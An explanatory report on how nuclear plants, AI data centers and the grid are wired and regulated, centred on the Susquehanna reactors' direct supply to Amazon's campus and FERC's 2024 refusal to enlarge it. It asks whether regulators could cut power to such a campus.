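# Data centers supplied by nuclear plants, and regulators' power to cut them off

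## How a reactor, a data center and the grid are connected, and who regulates each

A large AI data center can draw several hundred megawatts around the clock, and technology companies have turned to nuclear plants for some of that supply. A few build next to a reactor and run a line straight to it. Others sign a contract for a reactor's output but take their power from the public grid. Requests to build beside power plants of all kinds have grown quickly in the territory of PJM, which operates the grid across 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, D.C. According to two PJM managers, these requests totaled about 5,000 megawatts in March 2024 (Horger, 2024, *Co-Located Load Guidance*) and nearly 8,500 by November (Bresler, 2024, *Overview of Large Co-Located Load Issues*), roughly the output of eight large reactors.

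A nuclear supply could plausibly help or hinder a government that wanted to stop one of these campuses, perhaps because an AI system running there had become dangerous. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, can order a reactor to shut down, a power with no close equivalent for gas turbines. But a campus with a private line from a power plant may escape the usual means of cutting off a grid customer. Which effect is stronger depends on how the campus is wired and who has the legal power to open each switch.

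### Three layouts

The point of interconnection is where a plant's own equipment ends and the transmission grid begins. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. Its *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025) defines a co-located load as a customer physically connected to a plant's facilities on the plant's side of that point. Power that reaches a customer this way is "behind the meter", while power that arrives through the public grid is "in front of the meter". As Bresler pointed out, a data center can share a site with a generator and still be a front-of-the-meter customer if its electricity comes through the grid.

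A plant-only campus has a line from the plant and no grid supply. In Horger's example, an 800-megawatt generator supplies a 300-megawatt campus and sends the remaining 500 megawatts to the grid. If the generator suddenly stops and nothing disconnects the campus, the campus starts drawing 300 megawatts from the grid, a load that PJM never planned to serve. PJM therefore requires protective equipment that disconnects the campus when the generator fails. According to Bresler, the campus then gets no power unless it has enough backup generation on site.

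In that layout, the campus is off the grid, but the plant stays connected to the grid and synchronized with it. Constellation, a company that owns nuclear plants in PJM's territory, calls such a customer "fully isolated", meaning that the customer's equipment physically prevents it from receiving electricity or other services from the transmission system. FERC uses a similar phrase, "fully islanded", for a much rarer arrangement in which the generator and the customer are both electrically disconnected from the grid.

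Companies disagree about whether a campus powered only by a plant really does without the grid. Those that commented in FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2025) had a financial stake in the answer, since it determines who pays for transmission. Constellation argued that generators serving isolated campuses receive no grid services on the campuses' behalf. American Electric Power, a utility, replied that a campus relies on the grid constantly for as long as its generator is synchronized with it. Dominion, another utility, gave the example of equipment that detects and isolates electrical faults, which needs a strong surge of current that small isolated systems often cannot supply. Constellation may have a fair point about billing, but the utilities have the stronger argument about the physics, because a plant built to run in sync with the grid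 is exposed to whatever happens there.

A dual-supply campus also sits behind the plant's meter, but it has the right to draw on the grid when the plant supplies too little power. FERC told PJM in December 2025 to write clear rules for this arrangement. According to FERC's fact sheet, whoever buys transmission for the campus must choose among four services, some of which suit customers that can limit how much power they take from the grid. If a reactor stopped, the power available to the campus would depend on its transmission service and on how much the grid could spare that day.

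A grid-supplied campus has no private line to a reactor. Its owner may sign a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract for a plant's output, as Microsoft did for the restart of the Crane reactor in Pennsylvania. The contract is financial, and the campus still runs on whatever mix of power the grid is carrying, so calling it "nuclear-powered" refers only to the contract. If the reactor stops, Bresler notes, the grid goes on serving the customer.

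### What happens when a reactor stops

A reactor splits uranium atoms in a chain reaction, and the heat makes steam that drives a turbine. In a reactor trip, control rods drop into the core and end the chain reaction within seconds. The plant stops delivering electricity almost at once, so the campus loses that supply about as fast as it would if someone opened a breaker.

The plant itself takes much longer to shut down fully, because the radioactive fragments of split atoms keep giving off heat, known as decay heat, which control rods can't stop. The *Shutdown* passage of a Department of Energy training handbook puts this heat at 5 to 6 percent of the reactor's earlier power at first and under 1 percent after about an hour. The nuclear engineer Touran (2011) puts it at 6 to 7 percent at first and under 1 percent within a day. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, 6 percent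 is 180 megawatts and 1 percent is 30. Operators must remove this heat for as long as it lasts, and reaching cold shutdown, the state in which the reactor has been cooled and depressurized, takes many hours or longer.

After a reactor shuts down, the plant no longer generates electricity but still needs it to run the pumps, valves and instruments used for cooling. General Design Criterion 17 in the federal licensing rules (*10 CFR 50 App A*) therefore requires both an onsite and an offsite electric power system. The NRC's review plan describes the offsite system as two or more physically independent circuits, and includes the grid, the transmission lines and the switchyard in it. When NRC staff reviewed one plant's design, they looked for two separate circuits from the transmission network to the equipment that powers the safety systems. Some newer designs use passive cooling, which works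 without pumps, and can get an exemption from the two-circuit rule, but under NRC guidance they should still have at least one circuit from the transmission network.

A conventional nuclear plant therefore cannot be fully islanded in FERC's sense, even if its owner completely isolates the data center next door from the grid. The requirement also makes disconnecting the plant from the grid an unreasonable way to shut down the data center. ITC, a transmission company, told FERC that a lack of available transmission can force a nuclear unit offline for safety reasons. Disconnecting the plant would probably stop the reactor, and with it any data center powered only by the plant, but it would also remove the plant's preferred source of power for cooling and leave it relying on emergency generators.

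Most US reactors also shut down on a schedule, every 18 to 24 months, so that workers can replace part of the fuel. The outage commonly lasts about a month, during which a campus powered only by a single-reactor plant would have no supply. A plant with two reactors can stagger its outages and keep the campus running if one reactor can meet the campus's full demand.

Ordinary backup generation is poorly suited to a refuelling outage of about a month. Batteries usually cover minutes, and owners install diesel generators for emergencies of hours or days. PJM told FERC in 2025 that it was exploring ways to draw on at least 50 hours of diesel backup service during shortages, while a month has about 720 hours. To keep computing through a refuelling outage, a campus needs another reactor, a large gas plant or the grid.

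A campus supplied only by a nuclear plant cannot readily switch to the grid when the reactor stops supplying it. PJM leaves such a campus out of its forecasts and does not build lines to serve it, and Bresler warned that converting one into a regular grid customer could take a significant amount of time. Another power plant could replace the reactor. If that plant has already committed its capacity to PJM, though, its owner must first coordinate with PJM's operators, who may refuse during a shortage, according to Horger.

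Bresler also said that if campuses behind the meter came to support AI work that some people thought important for national security, political and regulatory pressure could build to keep them running after their generator failed, despite these limits. PJM wanted these customers in front of the meter from the start, so it had reason to stress the dangers of the alternative, but the prediction still seems worth taking seriously. In an emergency, a campus with no formal claim on the grid might still get power from it because too many people depended on the campus's computers.

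### Four ways to stop a campus

People who talk about "pulling the plug" on a data center tend to confuse four acts that have different effects and need different legal powers.

The effect of stopping the reactor depends on how the campus is connected. A campus supplied only by the plant would switch to backup generation within seconds and lose power when that ran out. A campus supplied by both the plant and the grid would switch to the grid, within the limits of its grid service. A campus supplied by the grid alone would carry on as before, even if its owner had bought all of the reactor's output.

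Disconnecting the line between the plant and the campus leaves the reactor running. In Horger's example, the generator would then send all 800 megawatts to the grid instead of 500, and PJM's guidance treats a plant with a campus behind it as still physically able to do that. ITC told FERC that nuclear plants are not designed to follow a fluctuating load, and Bresler warned that a large campus dropping off suddenly could cause power swings at the generator beside it. With notice, operators can manage both problems. Disconnecting the line cuts off a campus supplied only by the plant, just as a reactor trip would, but keeps the plant available to the grid's other customers. Cutting off a dual-supply campus would take a further step, since its grid connection might still supply it.

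Cutting the grid supply stops a grid-supplied campus once its backup generation runs out. It has no effect on a plant-only campus, and a dual-supply campus could keep running on the reactor.

Backup generation can temporarily reduce the effect of any of these electrical cutoffs. An order to the company to stop computing applies in the same way however the reactor, data center and grid are connected, and if the company complies, it does not matter how long the diesel would last. If the company refuses, or has lost control of its own systems, someone still has to cut the power. That stops the computers at only one site, and the company may be able to move the work to another.

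### Who controls what

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates the reactor. Its Part 50 rules govern the licensing of nuclear plants, and it ordered reactors to shut down in 1979 and 1987. It does not license data centers and can affect them only through its authority over the plant.

FERC controls the terms on which a plant connects to the interstate grid. For a plant in PJM, those terms are set out in an interconnection service agreement, a contract that PJM files with FERC, and PJM tells plant owners that any direct supply to a data center must comply with it. In November 2024, FERC declined to amend such an agreement for Amazon's campus at the Susquehanna nuclear plant, Utility Dive reported. In its December 2025 order, FERC held that it does not lose jurisdiction over a generator's connection merely because a customer is located behind the point of interconnection. It also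 cited court rulings that let it require physical changes to generating equipment if those changes are closely enough related to the transactions it regulates.

FERC's authority over the data center is much less certain. A data center that buys power for its own use is a retail customer, and the Federal Power Act leaves retail sales to the states. In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC accepted that states will keep regulating the terms of retail sales to large customers, who may sell to them, and the siting and construction of the projects. State utility commissions do most of this work. FERC declined in 2025 and again in 2026 to settle who has jurisdiction over connecting a large retail customer to the transmission system. States have historically handled these connections, and FERC had never claimed jurisdiction over them, according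 to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*.

PJM runs the grid from minute to minute, and in an emergency it can direct utilities to cut customers off. It is not a government agency, and its powers come from a tariff, a rulebook that FERC must approve. PJM's independent market monitor filed a complaint asking FERC to establish that PJM could turn large loads away, but FERC denied it and pointed to other open proceedings, RTO Insider reported. PJM then proposed to curtail large customers that had not brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan on October 9, 2026, because the curtailment rules intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The rules are still changing. In June FERC had ordered all six regional grid operators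 under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their treatment of large loads, and the operators filed proposals on November 16. PJM's proposal would study new large loads and new generators together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

The Department of Energy has limited day-to-day control. The Secretary can direct FERC to consider a new rule, and did so for large loads in October 2025, but the commissioners decide what to adopt. In an emergency, the department can order power plants to run and grid connections to be opened to them under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which Congress wrote to keep electricity flowing. It can also authorize certain reactors itself, outside the NRC's licensing system. Neither the department nor any of the other four bodies regulates computing, so an order for a company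 to stop its AI work would have to come from elsewhere in government.

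## The direct line from the Susquehanna reactors to Amazon's campus

The Susquehanna nuclear plant in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, has two reactors that can each generate about 1,260 megawatts. Amazon owns the data center campus next door, and a private line carried power to it from the plant's side of the point of interconnection. PJM called the arrangement the first of its kind between an existing nuclear plant and a large data center. Many of the engineering details became public during a dispute over enlarging the arrangement, most of them in FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024).

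Under a contract announced in June 2025, the campus was due to switch from direct supply to the public grid in 2026. Power Magazine reported that the switch would happen during a refuelling outage that spring, and PJM (2025) expected the campus to become an ordinary grid customer on June 1, 2026. The outage ended that spring, according to Talen Energy's *TLN Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). If the rewiring kept to schedule, the campus now runs on grid power and no longer depends on the reactors next door. The direct connection still matters because other companies have shown interest in copying it.

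### The site and the 300-megawatt limit

Talen, a power company, owns 90 percent of the plant and Allegheny Electric owns the rest, according to Power Magazine's *FERC Blocks PJM Proposal to Expand Amazon Data Center Load at Susquehanna*. In March 2024 Talen sold the neighboring campus, then called Cumulus, to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. The American Public Power Association put the deal at $650 million. The campus was to grow to as much as 960 megawatts, with Amazon's power commitments rising in 120-megawatt steps from 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator rejects amended Susquehanna power agreement*.

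FERC permitted the direct supply before the sale. In April 2021 PJM filed an agreement to study what would happen to the grid if the plant connected large data centers behind its meter. An interconnection service agreement followed on February 3, 2023, and FERC accepted it on March 17. It let the plant's operator, a Talen subsidiary called Susquehanna Nuclear, connect up to 150 megawatts of co-located load behind each of the two reactors, or 300 megawatts in all.

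PJM filed a second agreement on February 8, 2024, and FERC accepted it on May 10. Amazon bought the campus between those dates, when the 300-megawatt limit was already in place. The second agreement left that limit unchanged and only reduced the plant's capacity interconnection rights, which determine how much of its output the owner can commit to PJM as dependable supply. PJM later pointed out that nobody had protested either agreement, and FERC accepted both by routine letter.

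The reductions indicate that Unit 1 was the campus's regular supplier. Each reactor lost 13 megawatts of these rights for performance reasons, but only Unit 1 gave up another 148 megawatts for the campus. That left Unit 1 with 1,099 megawatts of rights and Unit 2 with 1,247. When PJM wrote to FERC in October 2025 about moving the campus onto the grid, it again gave the load as 148 megawatts and linked it to Unit 1. The 300 megawatts was therefore a ceiling, and the formal arrangements covered about half of it.

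In June 2024 PJM filed a third agreement, which would have raised the limit to 480 megawatts. PJM had found in its studies that the plant could send that much power to the campus without a material effect on the transmission system, but that more would require grid upgrades. FERC rejected the filing on November 1, 2024, because PJM had not shown that the agreement's special terms were necessary, so the limit stayed at 300 megawatts. According to ENR's *FERC Rejects Grid Connection Pact for Amazon Pa. Data Centers*, Talen said it could still develop the first phases of the campus.

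### The line and the breaker

In its filings, PJM calls the line and the equipment around it the campus's own "transmission facilities" and treats them as separate from the plant and from the network of PPL Electric Utilities, the local grid company. PJM was less sure who would operate them. In the third agreement it asked for legal and operational contacts because it might have no contract with the operator. PJM also told FERC several times that the plant supplied the campus "indirectly", which suggests that another company, perhaps a retail supplier, acted as an intermediary.

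Amazon was not a party to the interconnection agreement, which bound only PJM, PPL and Susquehanna Nuclear, the company running the reactors. The rejected version would have made Susquehanna Nuclear responsible for fixing any breach, whoever owned the line or the campus, so anyone enforcing the agreement against the campus would have had to do so through that company.

The line joined the plant behind the generating units, so power could reach the campus without crossing PPL's network. But the plant's equipment also connected to that network and can carry electricity in either direction. PPL told FERC that if a reactor tripped and the campus stayed connected, the campus could draw grid power through the plant's equipment.

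The 2023 agreement required protective equipment to keep PPL's power from the campus and to separate the campus if on-site generation failed. Susquehanna Nuclear later explained that when the plant lost generation, redundant signals went to an isolation breaker, which opened and kept the campus from receiving grid power. Utility Dive reported that Susquehanna Nuclear had installed the scheme and was responsible for operating and maintaining it. The scheme should still work if one signal fails, but it depends on the breaker opening.

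The protections had already failed once, in November 2023, about ten months after the agreement took effect. One of the reactors had an unplanned outage, and the campus drew power from the grid for several hours. Exelon and American Electric Power (AEP), two utility companies that opposed the third agreement, had inferred this because no load seemed to have dropped. Susquehanna Nuclear confirmed it, saying that the campus should have switched to the other reactor and that the draw on the grid was inadvertent. The company paid PPL for the service, changed the configuration and added equipment to prevent this from happening again.

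This is the most informative event in the record for someone hoping to stop the campus. When a reactor stopped, the computers apparently kept running on grid power, even though the contract barred the campus from using the grid. The later changes may well have fixed the fault, but stopping a reactor cut off the campus only if a separate piece of equipment also worked.

### One reactor trips, then both

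If the campus draws its full 300 megawatts, half from each reactor, 2,220 of the reactors' combined 2,520 megawatts are left for the grid, ignoring what the plant itself uses.

If one reactor trips, half the campus, a load of 150 megawatts, loses its source almost at once. The other reactor still produces 1,260 megawatts, more than four times what the whole campus needs. If it takes over the missing half, the campus keeps full power, apart from any interruption while the supply switches. Otherwise, the campus loses only the 150 megawatts, provided the protections work.

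One reactor could generate enough power for the entire campus, even at the largest size Amazon had planned. The 480 megawatts that PJM proposed is 38 percent of one reactor's output, and the 960 megawatts in the long-term plan is 76 percent.

If both reactors trip, the campus loses all 300 megawatts and the isolation breaker should open. A mechanical fault would normally stop only one reactor, but serious trouble on the surrounding grid could stop both. AEP's expert told FERC that Susquehanna cannot provide black start service, which means starting up without outside power. After a regional blackout, the grid would have to regain power before the reactors could supply the campus again.

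| Reactors running | What happens to the campus | Campus receives | Net flow from plant to grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Each reactor supplies half | 300 MW | 2,220 MW |
| One | The running reactor supplies everything | 300 MW | 960 MW |
| One | Half the campus disconnects | 150 MW | 1,110 MW |
| One | The grid supplies the missing half | 300 MW | 960 MW |
| None | The isolation breaker opens | 0 MW | 0 MW |
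| None | The breaker fails to open | Up to 300 MW from the grid | Down to −300 MW |

The capacity figures suggest that Unit 1 supplied the whole campus, about 148 megawatts, rather than splitting the load evenly with Unit 2. If so, a trip at Unit 2 would not have affected the campus, but a trip at Unit 1 would have cut off all its power until Unit 2 took over, assuming Unit 2 was available.

### Who could rely on the second reactor

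Talen said the plant's second reactor addressed the risk of an outage, S&P Global reported in July 2024. Susquehanna Nuclear told FERC that backup supply did not include grid power, that the campus had no right to grid service, and that an accidental draw from the grid would breach the proposed agreement.

Exelon and AEP doubted that the campus could do without the grid when a reactor failed. They pointed to November 2023 and argued that nothing in the agreement could physically stop the campus from taking power during an outage. They also objected to using the second reactor as a backup, because its owner had already committed its capacity to PJM and diverting it to the campus would take away a resource that other customers had paid for. If the campus did not use the grid, they said, it should run disconnected from it, which it could not do beside a nuclear plant.

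The table supports their claim about the second reactor. With one reactor down, the plant sends a net 960 megawatts to the grid whether the running reactor or the grid supplies the missing half of the campus's power. The meter's position determines who has to pay and whether anyone has breached a contract, but other customers are short by the same 150 megawatts either way. The shortfall would also come at a bad time, just after the grid had lost a large reactor.

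PJM's third agreement tried to control this. Susquehanna Nuclear would have needed PJM's authorization before using the second reactor as a backup, for both planned and unplanned outages, and in some conditions it would also have had to buy replacement capacity. PJM would have considered the region's needs first. The agreement also banned any equipment that could automatically switch the campus to the second reactor when the first one failed. If the reactor supplying the campus had tripped, the campus would have lost its normal supply at least until PJM responded, and PJM could have refused to authorize the backup.

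Those terms never took effect, because FERC rejected the agreement that contained them. Exelon and AEP had noted that the two earlier agreements did not mention backup generation or ban automatic switching. PJM's general guidance for co-located loads did require authorization, but FERC pointed out that it had never approved the guidance, which was not part of PJM's tariff. PJM thought the tariff arguably imposed some of the duties already, and an owner that diverted committed capacity could face financial charges. Such charges might well deter Talen, but they would not physically block the power as an open breaker would.

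PJM's independent market monitor sided with the utilities in the wider dispute over grid services, calling full isolation at a nuclear plant an "illusion". Constellation maintained that a relay scheme could switch a campus off whenever its generator tripped, but conceded that neither its own expert nor AEP's had reviewed the details of Susquehanna's scheme. PJM and PPL had reviewed them, and both supported the new agreement. PPL's support carries some weight because a failure would have hurt its customers. But PPL, the company closest to the equipment, also told FERC that it now considered the existing agreement unreasonable, and that rejecting the new one's stronger terms would leave it in an untenable position on reliability. The existing agreement remained in force.

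### When stopping the reactors stopped the campus

With the direct line in place, the campus would have lost its normal supply if both reactors shut down and the isolation breaker opened. The plant would still have drawn grid power for cooling, and only protective equipment such as the breaker would have kept that power from reaching the data center.

Shutting down one reactor would have been a much less reliable way to cut off the campus. It could have worked if the other reactor was already down for refuelling, or if Unit 1 was the one that stopped and PJM succeeded in keeping Unit 2 for the grid. Otherwise the second reactor had more than enough power for the campus. Talen refuelled Unit 2 in the spring of 2025 and Unit 1 in the spring of 2026, so the ordinary schedule kept one reactor available while the other was out. A safety order over a fault in one reactor would probably have left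 the campus running, unless the other reactor had the same fault.

Stopping both reactors to shut off the computers would also have taken far more power from the grid than from the campus. With the campus using its full 300 megawatts, the grid would have lost 2,220 megawatts, more than seven times as much. With the campus using 148 megawatts, the grid would have lost about sixteen times as much as the campus.

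Susquehanna Nuclear could presumably have cut off the campus by opening the isolation breaker while both reactors kept running. With enough notice to manage the change, the campus's share of the power would have gone to the grid. The terms that FERC described gave PJM and PPL no obvious right to disconnect a campus that was running as intended on the reactors' power. Those terms were meant to keep grid power out of the campus, and a breach would have started a contractual process among the three parties, with a possible referral to FERC.

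## FERC's 2024 refusal to enlarge the Susquehanna connection

On November 1, 2024, FERC refused to let the Susquehanna plant supply more power directly to Amazon's campus, as Talen and Amazon wanted, and it refused again on April 10, 2025. FERC ruled only on whether PJM had justified some unusual terms in a contract, so the case does not prove that the government can stop such a campus.

### The filing and the protest

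PJM filed the agreement on June 3, 2024, and asked for it to take effect two months later. The agreement would have raised the limit on direct supply from 300 to 480 megawatts and added terms on backup power, outages and metering. Amazon planned to expand in steps of 120 megawatts, and the full campus needed eight of them. The existing limit had room for two steps, and the new one would have had room for four.

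PPL and Susquehanna Nuclear, the other two parties to the agreement, supported it. Exelon and AEP protested on June 24. They told FERC that many similar deals would follow, that power plants would leave PJM's capacity market to serve private customers, and that replacing them would take years. They asked FERC to hold a hearing to examine the facts or, failing that, to reject the agreement. Pennsylvania's utility commission also asked for a hearing.

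Exelon and AEP also estimated that the deal could shift as much as $140 million a year in costs onto other customers. Their experts assumed a 480-megawatt campus running at 98 percent of its maximum and charged it one of PPL's ordinary retail rates, including transmission, distribution and taxes. Such a campus would use about 4.1 million megawatt-hours a year, so the estimate comes to roughly $34 per megawatt-hour. Susquehanna Nuclear replied that the $140 million was the revenue PPL would have earned if the campus had been its customer. PPL had built nothing to serve the campus, so it had no such costs to pass on. PPL, which would have collected the money, also disagreed with the calculation. The estimate looks more like a bill the campus avoided than a cost it caused, but that leaves open whether a campus synchronized with the grid should help pay for the grid.

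The legal side of this argument concerned a clause stating that the campus was "not Network Load". PJM's tariff offers two kinds of transmission service. Network service lets a customer draw on power plants across the region, while point-to-point service reserves capacity between two places. Exelon and AEP argued that every customer had to take one or the other, and that PJM was inventing a third category of customer, which paid for neither. PJM answered that the clause stated a fact, because nobody had signed the campus up for network service.

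Constellation and Vistra, another energy company, went further and argued that power delivered behind the meter neither comes from nor enters the interstate transmission system, which would leave its sale to state law rather than FERC. In their view, FERC could regulate the plant's connection to the grid and the measures that kept grid power away from the campus, but not the supply of nuclear power to the campus.

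### The test of necessity

Since 2003 FERC has required grid operators to use a standard agreement when they connect generators larger than 20 megawatts. Before that, generators and grid operators negotiated terms case by case, which was slow and let utilities favor their own plants. An operator can still depart from the standard text, but it must file the agreement with FERC and show that each change is necessary because of "specific reliability concerns, novel legal issues, or other unique factors". Showing that the new wording is as good as the standard, or better, is not enough. FERC expects only a small number of extraordinary cases to qualify.

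PJM made its filing under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, which covers rates and terms that a utility itself proposes, so PJM bore the burden of proof. Under that section, FERC can generally only accept or reject what the utility has filed, as the agency later explained in its *Brief of Respondent Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025). The extra 180 megawatts and the stricter operating terms were in the same document, so FERC rejected both.

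On August 2, the day before the agreement was due to take effect, FERC's staff asked PJM to explain why the new terms were necessary. PJM replied on September 3 that the arrangement was the first of its kind, and addressed each term in turn.

Some of PJM's explanations hurt its case. Under one clause, the campus's demand did not count as "station power", the electricity a plant uses to run itself. PJM wrote that Susquehanna Nuclear had never been confused about this, but that other companies claimed to be. Another clause required the plant's owner to follow PJM's procedures before any expansion beyond 960 megawatts. PJM included it because some other plant owners believed they could add a data center without notifying anyone or waiting for a study. Both clauses may have been sensible, but PJM had admitted writing them with other companies in mind.

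### The vote of November 1

Commissioners Mark Christie and Lindsay See, both Republicans, voted to reject the agreement, and the Democratic chairman, Willie Phillips, voted to accept it. The other two commissioners, David Rosner and Judy Chang, did not take part (Camacho, 2024, *FERC rejects nuclear-powered expansion of Amazon data center*).

In a short explanation, the majority identified six provisions in the Susquehanna agreement, including those on using the second reactor as a backup, that mirrored PJM's April 2024 general guidance on co-located loads. The majority reasoned that if PJM might offer the same terms to every similar plant, it had not shown that they were necessary for anything unique to Susquehanna. Other companies were already interested in similar arrangements, which made the terms look even less unusual.

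The majority stopped after finding that PJM had not met its burden. It acknowledged that the filing left "multiple important questions unresolved" and did not hold the hearing the protesters wanted. ENR noted that FERC did not address whether such agreements could affect demand on the grid or pass costs to other customers. FERC also did not find that 480 megawatts was unsafe or dispute PJM's studies of the larger supply.

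In his concurrence, Christie wrote that he did not want to approve the agreement as an experiment because approval would set a precedent that companies would use to justify identical deals. He quoted at length from PJM's market monitor, who had warned that if all the region's nuclear plants made such arrangements, costlier plants would have to replace their cheap power on the grid, and prices and emissions would rise. But Christie also said that he had an open mind and that this arrangement might turn out to be acceptable, and PJM was free to try again with better evidence.

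Phillips would have accepted the agreement and required PJM to report regularly on how it was working, including how the campus got its backup power. In his dissent, he called the decision "a step backward for both electric reliability and national security". On reliability, he pointed out that FERC was rejecting protections that PPL said would help. On national security, he argued that the United States needed to lead in AI, and that AI needed data centers with dependable electricity. The majority replied that he had given no details of how its order would harm either, and Christie called both claims "simply unproven on this record".

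Phillips made the stronger argument on reliability. The campus kept its existing supply, but PJM lost the stronger controls over backup power, so anyone who wanted an outside body to be able to limit the campus's power had reason to regret the decision. His argument about national security was much weaker. He did not explain why another 180 megawatts at one site mattered so much when the formal arrangements covered only about half of the 300 megawatts that FERC already allowed.

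### The rehearing and the appeal

A company that wants to challenge a FERC order in court must first ask FERC to reconsider it. PJM, which had made the filing, chose not to ask, so Susquehanna Nuclear did. According to a summary in the Troutman Energy Report, the company argued that FERC had replaced the usual test of necessity with a new one and had rejected good terms merely because other companies might want them too.

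FERC upheld the rejection on April 10, 2025, by the same 2–1 vote, with Phillips, who was no longer chairman, dissenting again. It said it had consistently treated uniqueness as essential to the test. Vistra had asked whether the decision prevented other plants with data centers from seeking special agreements, and FERC confirmed that the decision did not. A Talen spokesperson said the company was not surprised and would continue an appeal it had already filed, according to Nuclear News' *FERC denies Talen-Amazon agreement—again* (2025).

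Part of the disagreement over the test is about the word "other". Susquehanna Nuclear read "specific reliability concerns, novel legal issues, or other unique factors" as three separate ways to qualify, with only the last requiring anything unique. FERC told the court that "other" makes uniqueness a condition of all three, just as "an inn, hotel, motel, or other place of lodging" implies that an inn is a place of lodging. It added that because every site has peculiarities, a looser reading would make a rare exception routine.

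FERC's reading is grammatically reasonable, but it puts the first company to try a new arrangement in a difficult position. If PJM writes terms that would make sense at any nuclear plant, FERC counts their general usefulness against them, yet no standard agreement contains them. Susquehanna Nuclear called this "an untenable Catch-22". It also argued that FERC had created the strict test to stop utilities from favoring their own power plants, which was not a risk here because the three parties were unaffiliated. FERC replied that the company had no right to special terms while it waited for general ones, and that it could propose a better-justified agreement at any time.

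On March 24, 2025, PJM told FERC in a separate case that it was rescinding the guidance at the center of the majority's reasoning until FERC decided on rules for the whole region. FERC upheld its rejection of the agreement 17 days later without considering the withdrawal. It told the court that it had to judge the agreement on the evidence available in November 2024 and that Susquehanna Nuclear had never asked it to reopen the record. Talen had instead written on April 9 to ask for a decision as soon as possible. That may be a good procedural answer, but when FERC upheld the refusal, its main ground was the agreement's resemblance to guidance that PJM had already withdrawn.

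Susquehanna Nuclear petitioned the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit on January 15, 2025, and again on May 12, after the rehearing. In its August brief, the company argued that FERC had misapplied its own test, according to Bloomberg Tax's *FERC Arbitrarily Rejected Amazon Nuclear Energy Deal, Court Told* (2025). Its lawyers said the orders rested on "a series of fundamental legal errors", as quoted in E&E News' *Talen urges court to reverse FERC order on nuclear power*.

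By the time of that brief, Talen and Amazon had agreed to give up the direct supply. In its reply of October 3, FERC cited this change and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Susquehanna Nuclear had solved its own problem and now wanted advice about hypothetical future projects. A victory would not by itself have delivered the extra power, because Susquehanna Nuclear was asking the court to send the matter back to FERC, which would then have had to decide again whether to approve the agreement.

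A FERC (2025) case list updated on October 6, 2025, included the appeal but no outcome. It is unclear whether the court has since ruled or dismissed the case. If the campus has completed its move to the grid, FERC's argument that there is nothing left to decide looks strong.

### What Talen and Amazon did next

After the refusal, the data center kept the direct supply that FERC had already permitted, and construction continued. About a year later, Talen told investors that the site "continues to be built at an amazing speed and has been electrified", according to Statementdog's transcript of the company's earnings call, *Talen Energy Corp (TLN) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Talen had good reason to sound enthusiastic, but it would have been hard to describe the site this way if it had lost power.

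Talen and Amazon announced a new contract on June 11, 2025, two months after the rehearing order. Amazon would buy up to 1,920 megawatts through 2042, in a deal with a nominal value of $18 billion, according to Quartr's *Talen Energy (TLNE) Status Update summary* (2025). The power would reach Amazon's data centers through the public grid, and the deal would not need FERC's approval.

FERC had refused to raise the direct supply to 480 megawatts, and Amazon responded by contracting for four times that amount. That is about 76 percent of the plant's output and more than either reactor can produce alone. Quartr noted that Amazon could use the power at several sites, so the total doesn't indicate how large the Susquehanna campus will be. The grid operator and the local utilities still have to find the capacity to serve each data center.

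Talen's chief executive, Mark McFarland, presented the change as an improvement. "We stayed flexible, we retooled and ultimately pivoted to a better commercial solution," he said in February 2026, as S&P Global reported. Talen did end up with a larger sale, but the companies lost the advantage of direct supply, which Talen had promoted in 2024 as a way to serve customers quickly and without expensive transmission upgrades.

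It is less clear whether the campus switched to the grid in 2026 as planned. Talen had told investors that the direct supply would continue until the grid connection was in place, so a delay in building that connection would have kept the private line in use. In November 2026, Talen Energy's *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement* (2026) still described the Amazon contract as a major part of the company's long-term income. That is good evidence that the deal survives, but it does not establish which line now carries the power, because Amazon would be paying Talen under either arrangement.

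### Whether FERC could have stopped the campus

FERC refused the increase before the additional supply began. A refusal at that stage can matter a great deal to a company planning a campus. If FERC had refused the original 300 megawatts in 2023, the direct supply might never have started, and Amazon would have had to wait for a grid connection or build elsewhere. But once a campus is running within its approved limit, refusing to raise that limit does not reduce its existing supply.

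Section 206 of the Federal Power Act is the closest FERC comes to having a power over an existing connection. It lets FERC replace, on its own initiative, terms that it finds unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. PJM told FERC that the earlier Susquehanna agreements, like the one FERC rejected, were open to such revision, so in principle FERC could have reconsidered the 300-megawatt limit. PPL had complained, in words close to the statute's, that the existing agreement had become "unjust and unreasonable." FERC left the agreement in force and opened a section 206 case on PJM's general rules instead.

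These procedures are too slow for an emergency. FERC took five months to reject the agreement, another five to confirm the rejection, and ten to issue an order in the general case. A section 206 case about one campus might move faster, but FERC would still have to explain what was wrong with the existing terms and what should replace them. Its order would change only the contract, and someone at the site would still have to reduce the supply or open the breaker.

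In this case, those who raised national security wanted the campus to have more power. Phillips made that argument in 2024, and Susquehanna Nuclear repeated it in court. On rehearing, FERC held that national security and international competitiveness were beyond the scope of its inquiry, which concerned only whether the special terms were unique and necessary. Someone who wanted to cut the campus's supply because its AI systems had become dangerous would probably have met the same objection. The majority did say in 2024 that national security is central to FERC's mission, so FERC might give it more weight in a different kind of proceeding. But FERC did not limit any customer's electricity in this proceeding because of what the customer was computing.

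In its brief to the Fifth Circuit, FERC said that it had exercised a "relatively modest power" over the connection to the plant and was not directly regulating the plant itself. That description fits what happened at Susquehanna, where the reactors kept running and the campus kept its supply, although FERC had reason to make its power sound small because it was defending itself against a charge of overreach.

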